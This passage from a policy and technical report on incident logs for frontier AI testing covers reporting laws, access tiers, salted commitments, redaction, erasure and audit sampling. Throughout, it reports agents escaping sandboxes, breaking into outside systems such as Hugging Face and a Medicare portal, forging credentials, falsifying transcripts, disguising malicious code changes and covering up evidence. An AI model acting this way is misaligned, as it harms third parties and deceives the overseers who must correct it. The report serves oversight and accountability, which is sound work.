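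The American laws cover internal tests better. California defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so an unreleased model can qualify. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the official text of SB 315, requires a developer's framework to cover risks from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight. California's framework rule has the same wording. But both states ask only for summaries of these risks, which a developer could write without keeping any transcripts.

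It's unclear whether California's law would have required OpenAI to report the July attack. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out two of the four kinds of incident, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out a third. The fourth involves deceptive techniques, which could include the agents forging administrator credentials and falsifying parts of some transcripts. OpenAI could argue that the attack didn't show a materially increased catastrophic risk, or that it happened during a test of hacking. The second argument seems weak because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of the developer. The first is harder to settle, and the developer makes the initial judgement.

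Anthropic's four break-ins raise the same problem. If the models believed that their targets were simulated, as Anthropic first concluded, they hadn't deceived anyone, and there may have been nothing to report. A law that required developers to report any unauthorised access to an outside system would not depend on what the model believed. It would produce more reports, some trivial, but an agency could sort a few dozen short reports far more easily than it could discover an unreported incident.

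### Technical standards for Article 12

Article 12 is too general for an engineer to build from because it doesn't specify a file format, a level of detail, or any protection against changes. The EU expects technical standards to supply such details. If the Commission formally recognises a standard, authorities must presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. Companies can also choose another way to comply.

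Two standards projects deal directly with logging. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The international bodies ISO and IEC have been developing ISO/IEC 24970, which describes common requirements for AI system logs and a shared structure for the information in them. Delays to the standards were one of the EU's main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

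Standards writers have to decide how much a log should record about people. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that usual entries such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI systems share a task. Many serious failures come from unclear responsibility or poor supervision. In hiring, for example, the log might show that a recruiter clicked "approve" on a shortlist, but not whether she had been told to check it or had only seconds to do so. The argument is persuasive about what investigations need, but it is less clear that Article 12 requires such records, since its text refers only to events that the system logs automatically.

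The people writing a standard for Article 12 also have to decide whether to require tamper-evidence. Ojewale and colleagues see a gap between general calls for traceability, including Article 12, and the concrete, tamper-evident logs a company would need to show what it had done. The standard could close part of that gap by requiring hash chains and at least one outside witness. Cost would be a poor reason not to require these. But the standard would bind only companies that build high-risk systems and choose to follow it. A laboratory could use the same format for its internal tests, though the EU would have to change the law to require this.

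## Deciding who may read the log and keeping secrets in it

A technical standard can specify a log's format, but someone still has to decide who may read it. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives selected evaluators deep access and lets them share evidence and conclusions. This approach is reasonable, but it lets the company choose who reads entries that might embarrass it.

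### What openness and confidentiality protect

Outsiders who can read a log can check the developer's account of an incident, and other developers can learn of a danger before it reaches them. In July, for example, any laboratory that used the same package server as OpenAI would have wanted to know at once that agents could reach the internet through it. Victims need the log to seek redress, because a company can't claim compensation for a break-in if it doesn't know whose agent was responsible.

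Different kinds of information need to stay confidential for different lengths of time. Details of an unpatched weakness are dangerous until users have installed a fix, which may take weeks or months. Instructions for making a pathogen more infectious stay dangerous indefinitely. A training method loses much of its commercial value once rivals find a better one. Personal data should stay confidential for as long as anyone holds them, and the law limits how long that can be. Engineers will write candidly only if they know in advance how others may use their entries. A developer should therefore attach a reason and a review date to every confidential field, such as "security weakness, review in 90 days".

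Disputes arise where the categories overlap. If a developer rewarded its model for never giving up on a hacking task, the reward would be both a trade secret and a possible cause of a break-in. Wei and Heim (2026) point out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning, while sharing information about security weaknesses carries risks. An agent's escape from its sandbox usually involves both a safety hazard and a security weakness.

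### One incident and six kinds of reader

Suppose an agent in a hacking test escapes its closed network through a previously unknown flaw in a file-transfer program, breaks into a payroll company, and copies the salary records of 3,000 people. The log covers the model's training history and the transcript, which contains the working attack. In another entry, a named engineer writes that she saw an alert the day before and took it for a false alarm.

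| Reader | Purpose | What the reader should see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | To judge the developer's conduct | Dates, model, kind of harm, number of people affected, main decisions, log head, a label on each redaction | The flaw until users can fix it, training details, names of staff |
| Affected parties | To repair the damage and claim compensation | Payroll company: every action on its systems. The 3,000 people: which of their data the agent copied. Maker of the program: the flaw, immediately | Other victims' data, training details |
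| Other developers | To prevent a similar escape | How the agent got out, which signs staff missed, which repairs worked | Training details, names, salary records |
| Accredited auditors | To check that the log is accurate and complete | A list of all runs and any transcript they choose, with staff identified by role | Salary records |
| Investigators | To find the cause | Everything about the incident, including names and training history, and the model itself | Unrelated customers' data |
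| Regulators | To enforce the law and warn others | Unredacted decisions, the investigators' full report, and other records on demand | Anything outside their legal powers |

Access doesn't simply increase from the top of the table to the bottom. The payroll company needs an exact list of the copied files, but an auditor doesn't. The maker of the flawed program should hear about the flaw before any regulator, since only the maker can repair it.

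The tiers developers now offer are narrower. Reuters reports that Anthropic is developing three, all for evaluators. The middle tier, between SecureBio's and METR's, will offer less access than METR has but similar rights to publish. OpenAI has negotiated separately with each of its four assessors. Mother Jones objects that their time and access differ greatly, and that in many cases OpenAI can approve individual members of the research teams. Access should depend on the reader's role, under rules the developer publishes before an incident. Otherwise, a developer could offer better terms to evaluators it expects to be lenient.

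METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that companies will sometimes give up control over publication. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed internal models and non-public information without a right to approve the joint report. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

Accreditation should also cover security. After its two security incidents, METR described the controls that had contributed to its SOC 2 Type I certification, which is based on a standard review of whether an organisation's safeguards are well designed at a single point in time. A Type II review also tests whether they work over several months. Accreditors could reasonably require a Type II review before an auditor takes full transcripts away, and let auditors without one read them on the developer's premises.

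### Reports to governments and other developers

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts information by subject. Details of development and deployment, such as current training runs and planned uses, would go only to governments. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. The second group includes near misses and evidence of dangerous abilities, so a developer would have to report an agent that broke out of its sandbox even if it harmed nobody. The paper's table of recipients doesn't include the public or the victims.

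They want government recipients to have the security to protect the information, the expertise to understand it, the legal authority and resources to act on it, and enough independence to act impartially. They accept that governments will need time and talent to build this combination, and suggest sending different information to different agencies. In the payroll case, a cybersecurity agency could receive details of the flaw, and a privacy regulator could receive the list of people affected.

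The division by subject is hard to apply. Kolt and colleagues don't draw a precise line, and they give the example of a technique for making a model follow its developer's intentions, which is both a safeguard and part of how the model works. In a log, somebody has to classify each field in advance, because a developer deciding after an incident could label almost anything "development".

Their scheme also requires reciprocity, so only developers that contribute information receive any. This gives companies a reason to join. But a developer that refuses to share may be careless in other ways, and its agents could harm people who had no say in the refusal. Urgent warnings should therefore go to every developer, while detailed analyses could go only to contributors.

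### METR's proposal for investigations

METR's *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* (28 July 2026) recommends that companies track all misalignment incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. Companies would have to choose which incidents to investigate fully, since a full investigation could take months and the Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 incidents.

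According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, and how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident. They should also ask whether the agent tried to deceive people or would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether several copies of a model colluded. Then they should look for the cause, for example by checking whether particular training runs rewarded similar behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would work.

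Besides transcripts, interviews and model access, METR wants investigators to be able to use AI classifiers to search the training data for earlier cases. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

Investigators can't run an ablation test if the developer has discarded the training data, and a re-run is unreliable if nobody recorded the test environment. The developer should therefore preserve both and put their hashes in the log, so that investigators can confirm they have received the originals. Ablation also requires training a model again, which would be extremely expensive at full size, so investigators might have to use a smaller model that may behave differently.

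Developers would probably find access to training data the hardest request to accept. As a compromise, investigators could write the search, run it on the developer's machines, and take away only counts and a few agreed examples. Reuters reports that in October METR also proposed private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Readers need to know about those limits because an investigator who found no earlier cases may not have been allowed to look for them.

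### Recording who reads the log

Whenever someone reads a confidential entry, the log should add a new entry with the reader's name, the time, the records they opened or searched for, and their authority to do so. Hospitals keep similar records to catch staff who look up celebrities' medical files. If the working attack from the payroll incident appeared online, investigators could start with the people who had opened that transcript.

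Records of who has read the log can also help show what people knew. A list of everyone who had opened the record of the 27 June alert would have helped test OpenAI's claim that its incident-response leaders didn't yet know about the message board, though opening a record doesn't prove that someone understood it.

The developer shouldn't be able to see which log entries evaluators have opened, because it could use that information to prepare its answers or work out which employee had directed them to an entry. An outside custodian could hold the evaluators' reading records and give the developer only totals until the evaluators publish. The witness should receive log heads for these records too, since a custodian might want to hide its own reading of the log.

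AI models are now often the main readers of the log, and they can make mistakes, as the July investigators found. If the log keeps each model's instructions and the records it searched, another investigator can repeat the search with a better model. Each model should also have its own read-only account. METR argued in October that developers should treat the tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because some systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

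### Candour when entries may become evidence

Other laboratories need to learn from the engineer's entry about the false alarm, but the payroll company's lawyer could also use it as evidence.

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries and found that systems designed for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals tend to require opposite rules. The prospect of a fine, for example, discourages people from reporting voluntarily. They suggest running several systems, each with one goal. Regulators may also have a reason not to ask for reports that could make them look bad.

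Aviation has such a division. Pilots can report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can keep reporters anonymous. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, unless it involved a crime or an accident. Crash investigations are separate and have their own limits on disclosing cockpit recordings.

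American hospitals offer another model. Under a 2005 law, a hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to a patient safety organisation, and courts generally can't obtain that analysis. The protection doesn't cover the patient's original medical record.

AI developers could divide their records in the same way. The log would contain the alert, the time the engineer opened it, and her decision, all of which a court could demand. Her later explanation of why she misread the alert would go to a separate confidential system run by a body that doesn't regulate AI. This would let her speak candidly without letting the company hide what happened. However, the best explanation of a decision is often the one someone writes at the time, which would stay in the log, where a court could demand it. The three states' exemptions from public-records laws help only a little, because they keep some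 incident reports from the public but not necessarily from a court.

### Salted commitments

A commitment is a published fingerprint that binds its author to a hidden value. A plain hash is enough if nobody can guess the value, but it gives little protection if the value is easy to guess. If a laboratory publishes the hash of a result known to be either "pass" or "fail", a reader can hash both words and see which one matches. A score out of 20 would take at most 21 tries, and the name of one of 5,000 employees at most 5,000, which a laptop can do in under a second.

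The laboratory can prevent this with a salt, a random number that it adds before hashing:

1. It generates a new random salt, r, of 128 bits.
2. It computes c = H(r ‖ "fail") and publishes c.
3. It keeps the salt and the result in a restricted store.
4. To reveal the result, it hands over both, and the reader computes the hash and compares it with c.

A reader who guesses "fail" can no longer check the guess without also guessing the salt. There are 2¹²⁸ possible salts, so trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. The laboratory can't change its answer to "pass" either, because it would need to find a salt that gave "pass" the same hash.

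Each value needs its own salt. If a laboratory used one salt for five runs, every failed run would have the same commitment, and readers could see how the results were grouped.

Salts are useful even if the developer never publishes the entries. In the earlier Merkle tree example, the inspector received the hash of entry 4 as part of the proof for entry 3. If entry 4 had contained only a score, the inspector could have found it by hashing each possible score until one matched. A witness that received the head of a log of four scores would have only 21⁴, or 194,481, combinations to try. Real entries contain times and identifiers that make guessing harder, but with a salt the developer doesn't have to rely on them.

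### Redacting a field without breaking the log

If a developer deletes a name from an ordinary hashed entry, the hash no longer matches. It can avoid this by committing to each field separately:

1. The recorder gives every field its own salt and hashes the salt, the field's name and its value together.
2. It hashes the list of these commitments, and the result becomes the entry's hash in the log.
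3. A reader entitled to a field receives its value and salt.
4. For a redacted field, the reader receives only the commitment.
5. The reader recomputes the commitments for the visible fields, adds the ones for the hidden fields, and hashes the whole list. The result should match the entry's hash, which the reader can check against the log head in the usual way.

An entry from the payroll incident might look like this once users have installed the fix:

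| Field | Full entry | Copy for other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Saturday, 14:20 UTC | Saturday, 14:20 UTC |
| Way out | Flaw in file-transfer program | Flaw in file-transfer program |
| Training run | Run 118, second reward scheme | Commitment; "trade secret" |
| Engineer | Her name | Commitment; "personal data" |
| Decision | Continue testing | Continue testing |

Other developers can see that two fields are missing and why, and can check that nobody has altered the other three. If the developer later releases the training details, the others can confirm that these match what it originally logged. An IETF standard for digital credentials already uses this technique to let people prove their age, for example, without showing their address.

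The salts take up little storage. Sharif's busy agent, with 10,000 records a day and twelve fields in each, would need about 2 megabytes of them a day. Transcripts need more planning because a name may appear anywhere in them. If the recorder commits to each message separately, the developer can hide one message and leave the rest readable.

Field-by-field redaction doesn't prevent a developer from hiding an embarrassing sentence under "trade secret", so someone who can read the full entry has to check the labels. METR (2026) did something similar when it read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published a review of both Anthropic's argument and the redactions in the public version. In the July inquiry, readers had to rely mainly on the investigators' general statement about redactions, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. With separate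 commitments, readers could also have counted the redactions and seen the reason for each.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows a reader that hidden data meet some condition without revealing anything else about the data. Suppose a model crosses a threshold if it solves at least 30 of 100 hacking tasks. The laboratory finds that the model solves 22 and wants to prove that the score is below 30 without revealing the score or which tasks the model solved.

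1. The laboratory logs a salted commitment to the outcome of each task.
2. It agrees with the reader on a program that checks the outcomes against the commitments, adds them up, and tests whether the total is below 30.
3. The laboratory runs the program on the secret outcomes and salts, using software that also produces a proof.
4. The reader checks the proof against the public commitments. A false claim has only a negligible chance of passing.

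For 100 outcomes, this should take an ordinary computer seconds or minutes. But the proof covers only the arithmetic, so a laboratory that logged false outcomes could still produce a valid proof.

To rule that out, the laboratory would have to prove that its model produced the outcomes. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) did this for small models, letting readers check claims about accuracy or fairness while the weights stayed secret. Proofs for large models take far more computation. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes.

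If an agent called such a model 50 times for each of the 100 tasks, the laboratory would need 5,000 proofs, which at 15 minutes each would occupy one processor for about 52 days. The leading models are probably much larger, and agents often work with much longer inputs, so real proofs would take longer. The proofs would still not show that the model had performed as well as it could, or that the laboratory sold the same model it had tested. Logging a commitment to the model's weights at both the test and the release would show whether the two models were the same.

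### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor also signs a statement, called an attestation, that includes a hash of the program. This lets a developer and an auditor run a test together without showing each other their secrets:

1. They agree on the test program and note its hash.
2. The processor loads the program and issues an attestation.
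3. Both sides check the hash in the attestation.
4. The developer sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted questions, which only the sealed program can open.
5. The program runs the test and releases a signed result, which goes into the log.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran common safety benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an openly available model. Secure hardware is also much faster than zero-knowledge proofs. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chip, researchers connected with Phala, which sells secure-hardware services, found that the chip's protection slowed most typical queries by less than 7%.

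The weakness is that readers have to trust the chip. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. An attacker could use such keys to forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has in its own data centre. The machine should therefore be in a building that neither the developer nor the auditor controls.

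Salted commitments and separate fields require few enough resources to use in every log, and they meet most needs. Secure hardware makes sense for tests in which both the model and the questions are secret. Zero-knowledge proofs are practical today mainly for calculations on results already logged.

### Deleting personal data from a permanent log

European data protection law lets people require organisations to erase their personal data in some circumstances, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data. The law makes exceptions for legal claims and for duties under EU or national law. The engineer in the payroll case therefore probably couldn't have her name erased while a lawsuit was likely, but the developer would have no general right to keep it forever.

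The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, addressed a similar conflict in July 2026. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) state that technical impossibility doesn't excuse organisations from following the law. Organisations have to plan for erasure from the start, and can't assume that they may keep personal data for as long as the blockchain exists. The guidelines apply most directly to a developer that puts entries on a public blockchain. They only partly cover chains that a single organisation controls, but suggest that the same measures could be useful there.

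The EDPB advises keeping the personal data elsewhere and putting only evidence of their existence on the chain. It discusses three ways of protecting what goes on the chain:

- Encryption makes the data unreadable once everyone has destroyed the key. But encryption weakens with age, and someone may one day break it if the chain lasts indefinitely.
- A salted or keyed hash should no longer be linkable to a person after the organisation deletes the salt or key, provided that nobody has leaked it. The EDPB generally considers a plain hash inadequate on a public blockchain.
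- A "perfectly hiding" commitment becomes useless once the organisation deletes the original data and the random value it used.

Until then, encrypted or hashed personal data are still personal data. The guidelines describe salted hashes as a possible measure but later advise against putting hashed data on a blockchain at all, because it is often difficult to erase. A cautious developer would therefore publish only log heads, which are very unlikely to identify anyone if they cover thousands of salted entries.

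A salted hash isn't perfectly hiding, because someone with unlimited computing power could try every salt. An alternative, the Pedersen commitment, uses two public numbers, g and h, and computes C = gᵐhʳ, where m is the hidden value and r is random, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed prime. In a toy example, the prime is 23, g = 2, h = 3, and m is 1 for "pass" and 0 for "fail". A pass with r = 3 gives 2 × 27 = 54, which leaves a remainder of 8. A fail with r = 10 gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049, which also leaves 8. Because 8 fits both results equally well, no amount of computing can show which one the developer recorded once r has been deleted.

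Perfect hiding makes the commitment less securely binding. Anyone who could find both values of r could switch from "pass" to "fail", and the only protection is that finding them is infeasible with the enormous primes used in practice. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could find them. For a log that has to prevent cheating for decades, a salted hash may be the better choice, even if it hides the data slightly less well.

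With either method, a developer could erase the engineer's name as follows:

1. It deletes the name and its salt from the restricted store and all backups.
2. It has custodians and auditors delete their copies.
3. It adds an entry stating which field it deleted, on what legal ground, and who approved the deletion.
4. It leaves the commitment in place, so every hash and log head still matches.

The other fields remain readable, but nobody can still prove whose name was in the entry. If an outsider holds a sealed copy that any three of five key holders can open, at least three of them have to destroy their key shares. A single careless backup could make the name provable again.

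A dishonest developer could also use privacy as a pretext for destroying evidence. The custodian should therefore have to approve each deletion while an incident is open. The developer should be able to delete only the field that identifies a person, such as a name in one message, and not the whole transcript.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A court can also stop a company from deleting data it has promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The Times and other news publishers argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get round paywalls might be especially likely to delete their conversations. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

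The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and business customers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI normally removed deleted conversations within 30 days, but now had to keep them indefinitely, including those of people with no connection to the lawsuit. It stored them separately and limited access to a small legal and security team. OpenAI objected that the order undermined its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

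The duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September, after about four and a half months, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and preserve data from accounts the publishers had identified.

The dispute then moved from preservation to access. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size but later wanted to hand over only conversations that matched search terms, arguing that almost all the others were irrelevant. The sample came from December 2022 to November 2024, so it didn't include the conversations that users had tried to delete in the summer of 2025.

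The publishers had a fair argument for preservation, because nobody can check whether a deleted conversation mattered. But the order was very broad compared with what they eventually received. If OpenAI had preserved a random sample of the conversations due for deletion, the publishers could have tested their theory about paywalls while most users kept their privacy. A sample would work less well for a safety incident, because it might omit the only relevant transcript.

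OpenAI couldn't rely on the right to erasure's exception for legal duties to keep European users' conversations, because an American court order isn't a duty under EU law or the law of an EU member state. The exception for legal claims might have applied, but it is hard to see why it would cover every conversation of people who had nothing to do with the case.

A developer can reduce this conflict by storing records of dangerous-capability tests separately from customers' conversations. A court or regulator could then order the developer to preserve every test transcript without affecting the public. Separation is harder when an incident involves a product, because some of the evidence will be in customers' conversations. The developer should then preserve the conversations connected with the incident, log the reason for keeping them, and set a date to review whether it still needs them.

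## Testing whether a log works and where it fails

A stored transcript is useful only if someone can find it and has a reason to look. In April 2026 a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems during a test, and Anthropic held the transcript for about three months before a search found it. Checking hashes would not have exposed that delay, so an outside assessor also has to find out whether the log contains the events it should, how quickly staff can find them, and who reads it.

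### A procedure for an outside assessor

The order of the steps matters, because a developer that knows what the assessor will look for can add missing entries first.

1. Ask the witnesses directly for every log head they have stored, and use consistency proofs to confirm that the developer's current log extends all of them.
2. Have the developer send the witnesses a new head, so that any entry added after this point is visibly late.
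3. Get a list of events from a source outside the logging system and draw a random sample from it.
4. Look for each sampled event in the log, open the full record behind the entry, and check its hash.
5. Have staff reconstruct an incident against the clock.
6. Interview the people who decide what the log includes.

For evaluation runs, the source in step 3 could be the scheduler's list of jobs or a cloud provider's bills. For outside contact, other people's records are better because the developer can't edit them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki and rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. An assessor could sample posts from that history and ask OpenAI to produce the run behind each one.

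Public lists of incidents are quicker to use but less informative. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had 44 cases at its last update, and a developer's log should contain any that involve its own tests. But these lists depend largely on what companies have disclosed. The OECD incident monitor's entry on break-ins by Anthropic's models, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September. Its account begins in April because Anthropic had not yet disclosed the January incident.

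### How many events to check

Suppose a fraction f of the events in the comparison source is missing from the log. Each random check finds its event with probability 1 − f, so n independent checks all succeed with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of discovering at least one gap is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To reach 95% confidence, the assessor needs (1 − f)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − f).

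| Share of events missing | Checks for 95% confidence | Checks for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If 5% or more of the events were missing from a log, an assessor who looked for 59 events would very probably find at least one missing. The log may still have gaps even if the assessor finds all 59. A single missing event proves that the log is incomplete, and the next step is to find out why it is missing, because one broken recorder may have lost thousands of other events.

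Random checks often miss rare events. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it searched. If the log had lacked those six, an assessor making 299 random checks would have had a 1.3% chance of finding a missing run, and would have needed about 55,000 checks for a 95% chance. The assessor should also check every aborted run, every run with unexpected network traffic, and every run that preceded a threshold decision.

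The formula also assumes that the comparison source is complete and independent of the log. Suppose a laboratory's agents produced 10,000 events, and the source and the log contain the same 8,000. Every check will succeed even though a fifth of the events are missing. This could easily happen if the source and the log get their data from the same harness. A partial safeguard is to reverse the test by drawing entries from the log and looking for them in the source. If some are absent, the source is incomplete, but neither test can detect events missing from both.

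Wijk and colleagues used this kind of sampling in August, when they traced messages from the agents' board to the transcripts. They had to improvise the test after the attack, but an assessor can choose the source in advance.

### Rehearsing an investigation

Infosecurity Magazine suggests choosing one consequential action an agent took last week and explaining it from existing records alone. Staff would have to work out which agent it was, what it had permission to do, why the system allowed the action, what the agent had read beforehand, and whether they could have stopped it.

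In a harder version, the assessor starts with only what a victim would know. The assessor names an outside server and a date, and asks whether any of the laboratory's agents contacted it. Staff then have to find the run, the transcript, the person responsible, and anyone who saw an alert, while the assessor records how long each answer takes. The shortest legal deadline for reporting an incident is 24 hours, so a laboratory that needs a week to identify the agent fails the test. At least one rehearsal should exclude the engineers who ran the evaluation, since they may have left the company before a real inquiry.

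The assessor should also trigger a harmless alarm, such as a forbidden connection to a server the assessor owns, and measure how long a person takes to respond. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a similar test, in which OpenAI replayed records of the July attack through its new monitors. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This test was fairly easy because OpenAI already knew what the monitors had to find. An assessor could make it harder by replaying an incident from another developer. OpenAI's September incident is better evidence than the replay. A model reached the internet during training, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Both sets of figures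 come from OpenAI.

The interviews should cover what people chose to leave out of the log, who can change that choice, and when someone last stopped a test because of an entry. The assessor should separately ask any outside partner the same questions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which the prompt said Claude had no internet access, but the test environment, run with the evaluation company Irregular, did have it. The report attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. If an assessor had asked each company who had checked that the network was closed, the answers might have revealed that neither had.

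### How three sets of break-ins came to light

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A month later, agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to plant malicious code in public software. The table compares how AISI and the two companies discovered what their agents had done.

| | OpenAI and Medicare | AISI's test | Anthropic's three incidents |
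|---|---|---|---|
| When the agents acted | 18 June, American time | 25–28 July | From April |
| What led to the discovery | A search of stored runs, after the Hugging Face attack | A security alert about outgoing data | A search of stored runs, after OpenAI disclosed that attack |
| Date of discovery | By 12 August | 28 July | 23–24 July |
| When it told those affected | 10 September | Before it published its report | 27 July |
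| Had they already noticed? | No | A maintainer had rejected the malicious code | Not the two organisations Anthropic could reach |

The agent in the Medicare case was researching medical spending for an internal test. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. Four weeks later OpenAI emailed a mailbox for tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours.

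The email came just under 83 days after the breach. News reports usually date the breach to 18 June and the email to 10 September, which are 84 days apart, but the first date is in American time and the second is in Australian time. A log avoids this error by recording all times in UTC.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government would examine why its own systems had missed the breach.

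AISI was much faster. Its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes of the alert, the evaluation team was reading the agent's activity, and within about an hour it had stopped all the runs. AISI's *Incident Report* is more critical than Infosecurity Magazine, which presents this as proof of the value of visibility. By the time of the alert, the agents had been acting outside their limits for up to three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and it might have taken much longer to notice if the agent had used an ordinary connection instead of Tor.

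Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day, and identified the three incidents by the next day. But the earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

All three organisations had the evidence before they knew they needed it. AISI did better mainly because an automatic alert reached people who looked at once and could stop the tests. A log therefore needs a named reader for each kind of alert, a deadline for responding, and a rule letting that reader halt a run. Someone should also regularly read a random sample of runs that triggered no alert. OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now monitors its frontier models in "most" internal and external deployment settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. An assessor should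 ask which settings it does not monitor.

### AI models as reviewers

AI models do most of the reviewing of transcripts, and their mistakes can be hard to spot. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the models wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and Wijk and colleagues could check only parts of it.

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had a similar model review the case again, which made the analysis worse. It suggested that the first reviewer might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the models' errors, but no human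 team could have finished in the six days they had.

An assessor can measure a reviewer's accuracy by planting known incidents in a copy of the records, never in the log itself. If the reviewer flags all of 59 planted cases, the sampling formula gives 95% confidence that the reviewer catches at least 95% of cases like them. The planted cases need to vary, since a reviewer that recognises every password theft may still miss a misleading status report.

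Sampling transcripts that a reviewer has dismissed is less useful. Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts and set aside about 472 million as unsuspicious. If someone read 299 of those at random and found no incidents, nearly 1% of the 472 million, or about 4.7 million transcripts, could still contain one.

Reviewers should also quote the exact passage behind each finding and give its location. An ordinary program can then confirm that the passage exists, which catches invented evidence but not omissions.

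### Signs of failure

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone rewrote old entries | The log doesn't extend a head that a witness stored | Go back to the last matching head and recover the rest from an outside copy |
| Runs never entered the log | The scheduler or a bill lists jobs that the log lacks | Have the scheduler create the first entry for every run |
| The recorder stopped | Missing heartbeats, or hours with no new head | Block dangerous tests while the recorder is down |
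| The comparison source has the same gaps | It gets its data from the same software as the log | Use a source that another organisation runs |
| The evidence has gone | An entry's hash has no file behind it | Keep files for longer and store a copy elsewhere |
| Clocks disagree | A result appears before its request | Synchronise clocks and record times in UTC |
| Nobody reads the log | Alerts with no response, or transcripts that nobody has opened | Name a reader, set a deadline, and test it with false alarms |
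| The reader can't act | Someone opened the alert but the run continued | Give that person authority to stop the run |
| An AI reviewer misses incidents | It fails to flag planted cases | Try a different model and have people check the hardest cases |
| People decide things off the record | A release has no approval, or many entries appear just before an audit | Make the release software require a signed approval |

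Several of these signs can have innocent causes. For example, a file may be missing because the law required the developer to delete it, but then the log should contain an entry for the deletion.

### Objections to keeping such a log

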